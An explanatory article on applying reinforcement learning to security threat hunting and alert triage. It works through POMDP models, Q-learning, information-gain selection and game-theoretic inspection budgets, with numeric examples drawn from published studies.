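# Reinforcement learning for threat hunting: choosing what to investigate and designing the reward

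## Threat hunting and reinforcement learning in brief

Threat hunting is the practice of searching an organisation's computer records for intruders that automatic detectors have missed. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers combine the two because hunters have far more places to look than they have time to search, and choosing where to look next is the sort of problem that reinforcement learning addresses.

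### Logs, alerts and two ways of working

Many large organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers and networks for signs of attack and responds when it finds one. The team works from logs, the records that machines write of their own activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that operating system logs record which program read, wrote or ran which file, and which network connections each program opened or accepted. Each entry is tiny, and one of the paper's test recordings, five minutes long, contains 1,229,728 log lines, with a single attack among them.

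Nobody reads the raw logs, so software checks them first. Detectors on laptops, servers and the network compare activity with known attack patterns or a statistical model of normal behaviour, and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Another system, usually a SIEM (security information and event management), gathers logs and alerts in one searchable place. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual three tiers of analysts. The first checks the alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third does the hunting and forensic work.

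The first tier's job is alert triage, which means deciding which warnings deserve investigation. Each warning already points to a machine and a time, whereas a threat hunter starts without one. According to the UK Home Office's *Detecting the Unknown* (2019), a guide for government departments, the hunter starts from a hypothesis: a specific, testable statement about what an intruder might be doing and what traces that would leave. One of the guide's examples is that if the WannaCry ransomware has infected the network, files will be renamed at a higher rate. Hunting is useful because most automatic detectors recognise only what somebody has already described, so an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the administrators' own tools may not trigger an alert.

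Both kinds of analyst work through leads. A lead is anything they could investigate, whether an alert, an odd event or a hypothesis. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (2026) defines a good hunt lead as a hypothesis with its supporting evidence, a rating of severity and priority, and the specific machines or processes to examine first.

Triage is more established than hunting. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which reports on a survey of security staff, found that alerts from endpoint security (the detectors on individual machines) trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, compared with 63% for evidence found during a hunt. These figures count what can trigger a response, so they don't show how many intrusions each route finds. About 16% of respondents do not prioritise their hunts.

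### One short hunt

*TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a manual from the US research organisation MITRE, provides the material for a small example. Suppose the hypothesis is that an intruder is already inside the network and moving from machine to machine. The hunters list behaviours that such an intruder would probably show and that ordinary users of this network rarely do. They then query the logs to count how often those behaviours occurred on each machine each day. The result is a grid of machines against days, in which machine 5 on day 5 stands out and becomes a new lead.

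They open it and find that a command prompt ran an unusual program. Unusual programs are common enough that this alone doesn't show whether the activity is malicious, so they check what started the command prompt. Its parent process came from a program the team had already identified as malicious, and the user account involved had run malicious programs before. They conclude that this activity is malicious too, and the incident responders take over.

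The hunt could have gone differently at nearly every point. If the hunters had counted by hour instead of by day, or by user account instead of by machine, the grid would have had different outliers. A query can be too narrow to return anything, or so broad that it returns more than the team can read. If several squares had stood out, the hunters would have had to pick one, and Daszczyszak and colleagues advise pursuing chains of connected hits before isolated ones. The odd program might also have been part of a software rollout. Administrators are among the most common sources of false alarms because their job involves moving between machines, running scripts and changing accounts, which intruders also do. A phone call to the administrator might settle the matter, but it would take up two people's time.

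Hunters must also decide when to stop, and an empty result doesn't settle that. The Home Office guide warns that an unproven hypothesis does not establish that no attacker is present, since the necessary data may be missing or the hunter may have overlooked something. CISA and USCG (2025), the US cybersecurity agency and the Coast Guard, reported such a case. Their team found no intruder in the network of a critical infrastructure organisation, but they could not look for every technique in their plan, partly because workstation logs never reached the central system and the logs they did have left out the full text of commands. Their result was therefore fairly weak evidence that no intruder was present. Such results also complicate training a program on hunts, because the training has to score each hunt and nobody knows the right score for these.

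### Why attention runs short

Each of these steps takes minutes, which add up over a day's alerts. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the SOC of a major internet company, where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed a person after software had filtered out duplicates and noise. (The paper's abstract gives a higher count, in the thousands.) Based on a user study with ten practitioners, they estimated that each high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes of work. At that pace, 300 alerts a day would take 50 to 100 hours, not counting any time spent on threat hunting.

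That company is large, and other SOCs look quite different. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI use in security operations, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and finds no standard benchmark for the number. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) describes a "mid-sized" organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day and would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each one ten minutes. The arithmetic is correct, but a vendor sponsored the paper, and 4,500 is about 45 times the median above.

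Few of those hours lead anywhere. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at one working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, and Ndichu and colleagues cite a share of about 0.01% of daily alerts linked to a true attack. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, practitioners attributed most of their false alarms to real events with a legitimate explanation. The detector had correctly noticed something that attackers do, but an employee had done it for good reasons. Better detectors can only partly help with these alarms, because someone still has to find the context, and each query uses resources.

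### The same hunt as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the program that makes the choices is called the agent. The state is the situation it faces. In a hunt, the state includes where the intruder really is, but the agent observes only what its queries have uncovered so far. An action is one of the agent's available moves: run the grid query, open machine 5, ask for the parent process, or close the case with a verdict. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action. An episode is one complete run, here from hypothesis to verdict. The policy is the agent's rule for picking its next action from what it has observed. A person can write a policy ("always look up the parent of an unknown program"), while a learned policy typically gives each available action a score or a probability.

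The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This example sets γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 10, a wrong one earns 0, and each query subtracts 1. The hunt above used three queries (the grid, the contents of the square, the parent process) and ended correctly, so it returned 7. An agent that guesses without querying, and is right half the time, averages 5, so training would favour investigating. Changing only the query penalty, from 1 to 2, reduces the careful hunt's return to 4. Guessing still averages 5, so training would then favour guessing.

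At the start of training, the agent may act almost at random. Over thousands of episodes or more, the algorithm makes actions that preceded high returns more likely and others less likely. This only works if the agent sometimes tries actions it does not currently rate best, which is called exploration. An agent that never queries a parent process can't learn that the query is useful. But exploring on a live network means using analysts' time on bad ideas and occasionally ignoring a real attack to see what happens, so researchers mostly train on recorded data or in simulators. A second difficulty is identifying which steps led to the reward, because a reward for the verdict arrives only after all the queries. Attack investigations are fairly short by the standards of the field. In a sample of 596 alerts, Li and colleagues found only a small subset of attack chains longer than ten steps.

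Supervised learning, the more familiar method, trains a program on labelled answers. Given 50,000 old alerts, each with an analyst's verdict, the program learns to reproduce the verdicts, including any errors. This may be enough for sorting a queue if the verdicts were right. It helps less with choosing what to look up next, unless someone has recorded expert hunts step by step. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of model answers, so the program can find routes that no analyst ever took, including routes that score well but that nobody wanted.

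### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Take 100,000 alerts of which 10 belong to real attacks, the 0.01% share from above, and assume for simplicity that each attack raised exactly one alert. The other figures are invented. A program sorts the alerts like this:

| | Flagged as malicious | Closed as harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
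| Total | 1,008 | 98,992 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the program finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious, here 8 out of 1,008, or about 0.8%. The 1,000 harmless events in the first column are false positives. They are only 1% of all harmless events, but an analyst would still have to open about 126 flagged events for each attack found. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, a point Ndichu and colleagues trace to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. Setting the program to flag more events would probably catch one of the two missed attacks, but the analyst would have to find it among even more false positives.

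Outside a test, nobody knows that 2 attacks were missed. A SOC can work out precision by investigating what the program flagged. To work out recall, it would also need to know about the attacks that everyone missed, which are the ones threat hunting is meant to find.

Threat hunting aims to reduce harm from intrusions, but no log records the harm that a hunt prevented. Anyone who trains or manages a hunter therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that aim. The share of alerts labelled correctly is plainly a bad proxy. A program could close all 100,000 alerts as harmless, find no attacks and score 99.99%, while the program in the table, which finds eight attacks, would score only about 99.0%.

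Human organisations also rely on proxies. According to Crowley, the number of incidents handled has been the most widely reported SOC metric for ten years in a row, with 70% of respondents citing it (only about 150 of the survey's 444 participants completed that part). He points out that the count can rise either because the SOC is improving or because the threat environment is getting worse. Time from break-in to discovery is closer to what matters, but a SOC can measure it only for the intruders it eventually discovers. A program's self-reported success is another tempting proxy. At the internet company that Li and colleagues studied, the older investigation tool reported a high success rate, but a manual audit confirmed 64.7%. A reinforcement learner has only the number to optimise and lacks the sense of the job's purpose that an analyst usually keeps even when given a poor target.

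### What the published work studies

Most published work under the name of threat hunting studies alert queues or simulated networks rather than a hunt like the one above. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026), a fair example, describes a system that first scores how unusual network traffic is, using a neural network that has learned what normal traffic looks like. A reinforcement-learning module then judges fixed-length windows of traffic, and a language model examines only the high-priority flows to help analysts decide whether to block, allow or monitor them. The paper reports tests on a public benchmark and a simulated dataset. The system may well be useful, but its reinforcement-learning module sorts traffic and does not form a hypothesis or choose a follow-up question.

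Other work is labelled more clearly. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) has "alert triage" in its title and applies reinforcement learning to the triage of alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Research closer to threat hunting itself often uses methods other than reinforcement learning. *ProHunter* (2026) describes a line of work that turns threat reports into graphs of an attack and searches the logs for similar patterns, which is a matching problem with no agent deciding what to ask next.

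Researchers prefer queues and simulators because a queue comes with past verdicts and a simulator with a known answer, while a real hunt may have neither. Even for alert screening, where data is easier to get, Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of their 87 core studies had evidence from working SOCs. Results from triage are relevant to hunting when the task is to choose among existing leads. They are much less useful for forming a hypothesis or noticing that the logs needed to test it were never collected.

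## An investigation as a sequence of choices

The hunters who opened machine 5 had to choose every step without knowing whether an intruder was there. The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that part of the state is hidden from the agent, here the intruder's whereabouts. "Markov" means that the true state, including the hidden part, contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

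The state is hidden because detectors make mistakes. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) starts from a simpler model in which detectors never miss an attack or raise a false alarm, so the defender always knows the state. When detectors can make mistakes, only the POMDP fits, and the defender has to use all earlier observations and actions to interpret each new observation.

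### The parts of the model

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on assessing security with limited resources, lists the parts of a POMDP. For an investigation they would be:

- the hidden states: whether an intruder is present, and on which machines and accounts
- the actions: run a query, pivot (follow the lead to another machine or account), escalate, dismiss or stop
- the observations: whatever the queries return, including nothing
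- the transition probabilities: how likely the hidden state is to change, for instance because the intruder reaches another server while the analyst is reading logs
- the observation probabilities: how likely each query result is if there is an intruder, and if there isn't
- the reward, which includes the cost of each query
- the initial belief: the probability of an intrusion before anyone has looked
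- the horizon: the number of steps available

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which concerns networks that control industrial equipment, adds the discount factor γ. In its model the attacker also acts at every time step, so a slow investigation can be harmful even if the queries carry no penalty.

The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it after every observation:

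b′(x′) = O(o | x′, a) × Σ P(x′ | x, a) b(x) ÷ N

Here b(x) is the old probability of state x, a is the action and o is the observation. P is the chance of moving from state x to state x′, and the sum runs over all old states x. O is the chance of observing o if x′ is the true state, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent first allows for what may have changed, then gives more weight to the states that would have made the observation likely. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that this is a modelling language and that a language model doesn't necessarily do the calculation. A designer can also skip the calculation and treat the full record of queries and results as the state.

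*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests AI systems on alert triage. A system can retrieve related alerts by rule, machine and time window, follow a user name or network address into other records, or look for spikes and rare combinations. It decides when it has enough information, then escalates or dismisses the alert. The test's records distinguish a query that the server rejected from one that ran and found no matches. An agent should make the same distinction, because only a query that ran provides evidence.

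### What a query is worth

Suppose a login has a 10% chance of being an intrusion. Escalating it immediately gives a reward of −5, plus 40 for the averted loss if the intrusion is real. Dismissing it gives a reward of 0. The expected reward for escalating is 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1, so an agent with only these two options should dismiss the login.

The agent can also run a query, such as checking whether the account has used this device before. The query carries a penalty of 0.5 and comes back suspicious for 90% of intrusions and 10% of harmless logins. Out of 1,000 such logins, 100 are intrusions, and the query flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 harmless logins. A suspicious result therefore raises the chance of an intrusion from 10% to 50%.

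| Query result | Chance of this result | Chance of intrusion afterwards | Value of escalating | Value of dismissing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious | 18% | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| Clean | 82% | 1.2% | −4.5 | 0 |

The agent should escalate after a suspicious result and dismiss after a clean one. Querying first is then worth 0.18 × 15 − 0.5 = 2.2, which is more than escalating or dismissing immediately. All of the query's value comes from the chance that it will change the decision.

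The same arithmetic gives a complete policy for an agent with one query available. The agent should dismiss the login without querying if the chance of an intrusion is below about 3%, query if it is between 3% and 50%, and escalate immediately if it is above 50%. If only 0.01% of alerts belong to a true attack, the share cited earlier, this query would be worth making only if escalation averted a loss of about 11,000 instead of 40. Nobody knows the loss from an undiscovered intrusion precisely, so whether the agent looks for rare attacks depends heavily on a guess about the size of that loss.

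Deciding when to stop also requires looking ahead, because the value of a query can depend on which queries the agent could run afterwards. Suppose the first result was suspicious and the agent could run one more query with the same cost and accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Escalating now is worth 15. Querying again and then deciding is also worth 15, so the extra query adds no net value. If another such query is available after that, the value of continuing rises to 16.1, because a clean second result would take the agent back to 10%, where one more query is worth 2.2.

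### Learning the value from experience

These calculations worked backwards, from the verdict to the query. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states the rule in general. Adewunmi, Raff and Purushotham (2026), in *SubstratumGraphEnv*, give it for a state that the agent can see:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the value of the best action in it, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In a POMDP, the belief takes the place of the state. For the login, s is "10% chance of an intrusion", and the query leads to either "50%" or "1.2%". Escalating is worth −1, dismissing is worth 0 and querying is worth −0.5 + 2.7γ.

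With γ set to 1, the query has the highest value, 2.2. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so the query is worth −0.5 and the agent dismisses every such login without running it. In this short example, any γ above about 0.19 makes the query worthwhile. Longer investigations need a higher γ, because a γ of 0.8 leaves only about 11% of a reward that comes ten steps later.

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the probabilities, which a security team may not have. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, does without them. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking that action there, and corrects the estimate after each step:

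Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The surprise, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action a′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the surprise the agent adds to the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1, and the agent's estimates are 15 for escalating after a suspicious result and 0 for running the query. If the query comes back suspicious, its estimate rises to 0.1 × (−0.5 + 15) = 1.45. If the next result is clean, the estimate falls to about 1.26. Over many logins, it will hover around 2.2.

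At the start, though, every rating is 0. The first query lowers the rating for querying to −0.05, below the 0 for dismissing, because the agent hasn't yet learned that escalation can earn a reward. Without exploration, it would never query again.

In some problems, the agent sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on the next situation. This is called a contextual bandit, and the γ term drops out because the action has no later consequences. Sorting a queue is a bandit problem if each alert gets a single decision and the analysts have time for everything the agent flags. If they don't, flagging one alert uses up time that another might need, so the choices affect each other.

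A designer can also train an agent on a longer investigation by treating each step as a bandit problem. *I2C-GRPO* freezes an investigation at a given point and scores several candidate actions without carrying the investigation forward. At test time the same policy runs whole investigations. This can work because the training includes a process reward, which directly rewards a well-aimed question. With only the penalties and rewards from the login example, the same set-up would teach the agent to dismiss everything. When training on single steps, the designer therefore has to build an action's value to the rest of the investigation into its score.

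### What published agents choose between

Published systems apply this framework to quite different choices, and some leave the agent little to infer. In *Reinforcement Learning for an Efficient and Effective Malware Investigation*, Dunsin, Ghanem and colleagues (2024) used Q-learning to examine computers after an infection. They infected 13 virtual machines, each running a different version of Windows, saved the contents of memory before and after, and drew up a flow chart of the investigation. The chart had 67 states, such as having saved a memory image or identified the operating system, with up to ten actions in each. In the basic version, the agent received a penalty of 0.04 for each step and a reward of 2 for identifying the malware. Other versions raised the final reward to 4 or increased the step penalty, and the agent learned fastest with the larger final reward and the small step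 penalty.

The paper's reported 94% accuracy in identifying malware measures how closely the agent's preferred actions in the 67 states matched a list of ideal actions that the researchers had written themselves (63 matches out of 67 would give 94%). It is not a detection rate. And if the list already contains the right action for every state, a program could simply follow it.

SubstratumGraphEnv has a related weakness, although it starts from much richer data. Adewunmi and colleagues built graphs from the logs of Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records which program started which on a Windows machine. The state is the process or other event where the agent is, and an action selects the next one. Each step carries a small penalty, and trying to follow a link that doesn't exist carries a larger one. The agent receives a reward of 100 for moving to a process with higher privileges and 5,000 for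 reaching a target fixed at the start. The researchers used a standard graph algorithm to find the longest path in each graph and made its end the target. Reaching it would show that the agent can navigate the logs, but not that it can recognise an attack.

Adewunmi and colleagues present their results as a test of feasibility, which seems right. On a graph of 6,033 nodes, one run completed 4,710 training steps in just under 11 hours, and the agent's predictions of future reward became much more accurate. On a graph of 104 nodes, training was extremely unstable. Average rewards were negative on both graphs despite a bonus of 5,000 for reaching the target, which suggests that the agents seldom reached it. The environment may be useful for testing later agents on event logs, but it has so far produced no evidence that reinforcement learning finds intruders in them.

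Some choices concern when to look. Hunting in real time takes a lot of staff and computing power, while hunting in batches needs less of both but can miss a fast intruder. *Chronohunt* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the pace of automated alert analysis to how much is at stake, the volume of events, the available resources and changes in the threats. In POMDP terms, waiting is also an action, since the hidden state can get worse in the meantime. The summary published by the telecoms company Ericsson describes the results as accurate and efficient but gives no figures or reward formula, so it's hard to judge how much the learning contributed.

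The agent in *TIBlender* comes closest to choosing questions based on evidence, although it does not use an organisation's own logs. In *TIBlender*, Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2026) built a system that monitors X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for posts about new attacks, groups posts that seem to be about the same campaign, and investigates each group using outside sources. Its reports could give hunters something to search for. The agent can choose from 18 lines of inquiry, including domain registrations, exploit code and phishing campaigns, or stop the investigation. At each step it can pursue up to four lines at once, one from each of four perspectives (infrastructure, technical, social and actor).

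The state is a list of 320 numbers that summarise the posts, the findings so far and the history of the investigation. No table could have a row for every such list, so a neural network, called a deep Q-network, estimates the Q-values. The network first learns to imitate past investigations and then learns from rewards. Language models run the searches and may override the network's suggestions.

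At each step the agent earns 2 points for every new indicator of compromise (a web address, file fingerprint or similar trace of an attack), 5 for every new vulnerability identifier and 3 for every new attack technique. It loses 1 point for every repeated action. A step that finds three new indicators and one new vulnerability but repeats an earlier action earns 2 × 3 + 5 − 1 = 10. At the end of the investigation, the agent earns up to 100 points for the quality of the report, plus bonuses for breadth and efficiency. The discount factor is 0.99, so discounting over the maximum of ten steps reduces this final reward by only about 9%. The formula also includes a penalty for investigating, but the researchers set its weight to zero.

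Over 31 days the system produced 8,288 reports, and the learned policy guided 5,820 of the investigations behind them. With the policy, the system found 10.0 indicators per group of posts and ran 27.1 queries, compared with 6.4 indicators and 19.9 queries without it. At the old rate of 0.32 indicators per query, the additional queries alone would have brought the total to about 8.7, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from running more queries and the rest from finding more indicators per query. An agent whose reward does not penalize new queries can be expected to run more of them. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the policy with a fixed rule, such as always checking domains first for phishing, so the experiment shows that guidance helped but not whether it had to be learned.

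### Choosing by information gain

The login example needed no learning at all, because once somebody had supplied the probabilities, arithmetic gave the answer. Methods based on information gain also start from known probabilities, and choose the query that should reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible states, and p is the probability of each. With two possibilities, entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it considers both equally likely. For the login, entropy starts at 0.47. A suspicious result raises it to 1 and a clean result lowers it to 0.10. The expected entropy after the result is 0.26, so the expected gain is 0.21.

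*Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness* (Kim and Dán, 2025) applies this idea to alert triage. The method uses an attack graph, which maps the steps open to an attacker and what each step requires. It maintains a probability for every stage the attack might have reached, and calculates how much an analyst's verdict on each current alert is expected to reduce the entropy of those probabilities. A version that needs less computation picks the alert that is most ambiguous, given the other alerts and the current probabilities. Both versions differ from the common practice of investigating the most reliable alerts first, since those alerts may have little to do with what the attacker can do next.

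The researchers simulated attacks and let the analyst check one alert per time step. They also trained a reinforcement-learning policy for comparison. The table shows how much each method reduced the error in the defender's belief after 50 steps, on a scale where 0% is the result of investigating nothing and 100% is the result of investigating every alert.

| How the method picks an alert | Analyst never wrong | Analyst wrong 5% of the time |
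|---|---:|---:|
| Largest expected fall in entropy | 93% | 80% |
| Most ambiguous alert | 90% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 66% |
| Lowest false-alarm rate | 60% | 44% |
| Random | 59% | 35% |

When analysts made no errors, reinforcement learning did as well as the explicit calculation. With a 5% error rate it did much worse, and at 10% it was no better than the rule that picks the alert with the lowest false-alarm rate. Kim and Dán think the errors made the rewards too noisy for training to settle on a good policy. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can perform poorly when analysts make mistakes, as all analysts do. But the comparison somewhat favored the information-based methods, which used the same attack graph and probabilities that generated the simulated attacks. A real security team would have to estimate these. Reinforcement learning was also a baseline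 in a paper proposing the competing methods, so a different training set-up might have narrowed the gap.

In *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, Kim, Dán and Zhu chose the alerts whose investigation would best distinguish an attack in progress from no attack, rather than trying to reduce uncertainty about everything, which isn't necessarily the fastest way to catch an intruder. In simulations of a four-stage denial-of-service attack, their method cut the time to detection by up to 79% compared with checking the alerts with the lowest false-alarm rate. That figure assumes analysts make no errors, and with a 40% error rate the reduction was only 16%. Against a stealthier attacker, one investigation per time step under the new method did at least as well as four under the false-alarm rule. Picking the most ambiguous alert, which did well in the earlier study,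 did relatively poorly against this attacker because the defender's beliefs about it were too inaccurate to show which alerts mattered.

The methods in both studies choose among alerts that detectors have already raised, so neither would help a hunter find an intruder who has triggered none. They also need a map of the possible attacks in advance. Kim and colleagues warn that their method could do worse if the network's vulnerabilities change or the attacker adapts. Handling such changes requires game theory and the models in the next section.

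### When each approach is preferable

Explicit calculation is the better choice when a team can list the plausible attacks and estimate the probabilities. It needs no training episodes, and the team can change a cost or an error rate without retraining. Its main limit is the size of the problem it can handle. In Kim and Dán's method, each additional step the attacker could take at a given moment can roughly quadruple the computation needed to update the belief. Ignoring improbable states cut computing time by 85% with little loss of accuracy. For large networks, the researchers suggest a separate attack graph for each part of the network, though this seems to make it harder to follow an intruder from one part to another.

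Information gain alone is a poor guide when the stakes differ between leads. For the login, the expected gain would still be 0.21 if escalation averted a loss of 4 instead of 40. But escalating would then never be worth its cost of 5, so the agent would waste 0.5 on a query that could not change its decision. A team that can estimate costs and losses, even roughly, should use those estimates. They also allow the agent to stop when further investigation isn't worth its cost, whereas Kim and Dán's method uses up a fixed budget of investigations.

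A rule that looks only one query ahead also misses queries that are useful only because they make later ones possible. Suppose the login query requires a device name, which the agent must first look up at a penalty of 0.2. The lookup reveals nothing about whether the login is an intrusion, so its information gain is zero and the rule will never choose it. Yet the lookup followed by the login query is worth 2.0. Such steps are common in real investigations, since an analyst often has to find out which machine held an address, or who owns an account, before running a useful query.

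The case for reinforcement learning is strongest in investigations like that, where early steps matter mainly for what they make possible and nobody can write down the probabilities. It needs a simulator or a large archive that can supply thousands of episodes, and a reward that people have reason to trust. The same holds for language models, which can choose from far more questions than TIBlender's 18. If each lead gets one decision and the decisions don't compete for time, a contextual bandit is simpler and should need less data. Whichever method a team picks, it should also test a sensible written rule on the same cases, a comparison the TIBlender study does not include.

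## Dividing a limited budget against an attacker who adapts

The login example assumed a 10% chance of an intrusion whatever the agent did, but real attackers may respond to the defence. If a security team always opens the same kinds of alert first, an attacker who finds this out can choose an attack that triggers other kinds. Research on this problem mostly concerns alert triage.

### Why a fixed order fails

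Overloaded analysts often prioritize alerts by severity. Ndichu and colleagues list this among the habits that form under a constant stream of weak alerts, and warn that it leaves blind spots that sophisticated attackers can exploit.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the blind spots can be. The paper uses Suricata, a free program that checks network traffic against a set of rules and gives each alert a priority, with 1 the highest. In the simulated network, ordinary traffic raises about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, and the defender can inspect between 500 and 1,500 of them. Two of the seven alert types have priority 1, and they account for 48,100 of these false alerts. A defender who can inspect 1,000 alerts and follows Suricata's order will therefore never reach those with priority 2 or 3.

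Four of the seven attacks in the simulation raise only those lower-priority alerts. They include web attacks and Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. An attacker who knew the priority order could run both every half hour with no risk of discovery.

Choosing at random what to inspect removes this safe option. Suppose a team can check one of two queues each day, and an attack that gets through causes a loss of 6 in queue A or 3 in queue B. If the team always checks A, the attacker uses B and the team loses 3 a day. If the team checks A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, the average loss is 6 × 1/3 = 2 from an attack in A and 3 × 2/3 = 2 from an attack in B. The attacker can't cause an average loss above 2 a day, even knowing the probabilities.

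The attacker must not know the outcome of the draw, and a regular rotation of A, A, B would reveal it. Tong and colleagues suggest drawing after the alerts have arrived, when the attacker has already committed to an attack. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a wider family of these models, Stackelberg security games, in which an attacker observes a defender's randomised strategy and then picks a target. Defenders have used them in physical security and wildlife protection.

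### The alert game

Laszka and colleagues introduced the first game model of alert prioritisation in 2017, and Yan and colleagues refined it in *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018). In both, the defender chooses a plan before seeing how many alerts have arrived, and considers only one period. Tong and colleagues dropped these restrictions, which made the problem much larger, and used reinforcement learning to handle it. Their work founded the reinforcement learning approach to alert prioritisation.

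In each half hour of the game, ordinary activity first raises false alerts. The attacker, who can see all the alerts, the earlier inspections and the defender's policy, then picks a set of attacks within a budget. These attacks raise more alerts, which mix with the false ones. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type and decides how many of each to inspect, picking at random within a type.

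The defender catches an attack by inspecting any one of its alerts. The probability of missing it is therefore the probability that every inspected alert belongs to something else:

p = Π C(Nₜ − Sₜ, nₜ) ÷ C(Nₜ, nₜ)

Here Nₜ is the number of alerts of type t, Sₜ is the number that came from the attack, and nₜ is the number inspected. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and Π is the product over all alert types.

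In the simulation, a brute-force attack, which tries one password after another, raises 1,230 reconnaissance alerts among an average of 7,200 false ones. Inspecting ten of these 8,430 alerts catches the attack about 79% of the time. A web attack raises only six alerts, among 1,600 false ones of the same type. Inspecting ten of these 1,606 alerts catches it less than 4% of the time, and reaching 79% would take about 370 inspections.

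The table adds a denial-of-service attack. Its last column shows what happens if the defender divides 1,000 inspections evenly among the seven alert types, about 143 each. Each of these attacks raises only one type of alert, and the figures assume that no other attack is under way.

| Attack | Alerts it raises | All alerts of that type | Caught by 10 inspections | Caught by 143 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
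| Brute force | 1,230 | 8,430 | 79% | almost 100% |
| Denial of service | 24 | 4,024 | 6% | 58% |
| Web attack | 6 | 1,606 | 4% | 43% |

An even split wastes inspections. Thirty would catch the brute-force attack 99% of the time, and moving the other 113 to the web attack's alert type would raise the chance of catching that attack from 43% to 65%. The best split also changes from one half hour to the next, because an attack's few alerts are easier to find when there are fewer false alerts of the same type. Taking advantage of this requires a policy that responds to the current counts rather than a fixed list of priorities.

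The defender's reward for each period is minus the total loss from the attacks that got through:

R = −Σ Lₐ Mₐ

Lₐ is the loss from attack a, and Mₐ is 1 if the attack took place and the defender missed it, and 0 otherwise. The loss is 3.6 for brute force and 2.7 for a web attack. After ten inspections of each type, the expected loss is about 0.7 for brute force and 2.6 for a web attack, so the web attack is the better choice for the attacker even though it does less damage.

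The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Inspections carry no penalty because the budget already limits them. Unlike in the login example, doubling every loss would therefore not change the best policy, so the defender only needs to know each attack's harm relative to the others.

### The double-oracle algorithm

Tong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the two-queue example, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to check A two thirds of the time. The alert game has far too many possible policies to list, so they use an algorithm called double oracle. It starts with a short list of policies for each side and extends both lists using oracles, procedures that find the best response to a given opponent.

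1. Solve the restricted game. At first each side has one policy, which spreads its budget evenly. The algorithm estimates the defender's return for every pairing of a defender's policy with an attacker's policy. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the mix of listed policies with the best guaranteed return for each side.
2. Train a best response for each side. A reinforcement-learning agent plays many episodes against the opponent's current mix, with the opponent drawing one policy from the mix at the start of each episode.
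3. Add both responses to the lists and estimate the returns for the new pairings.
4. Repeat until neither side's new response does appreciably better than its current mix.

Suppose the defender's list in the two-queue example starts with "check A" and the attacker's with "attack A". The defender loses nothing, so the attacker's best response is "attack B", which goes on the attacker's list. In the second round the attacker always attacks B, the defender loses 3, and "check B" goes on the defender's list. In the third round the linear program finds the two-thirds mix, with a loss of 2. No new response improves on it, so the algorithm stops.

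Training the responses is the hard part, because there are more than a quadrillion ways to divide 1,000 inspections among seven alert types and Q-learning would have to compare the values of all of them. Tong and colleagues instead have the defender's neural network output the share of the budget for each alert type, and the attacker's network output a probability for each attack. These outputs are continuous, so training can adjust them gradually.

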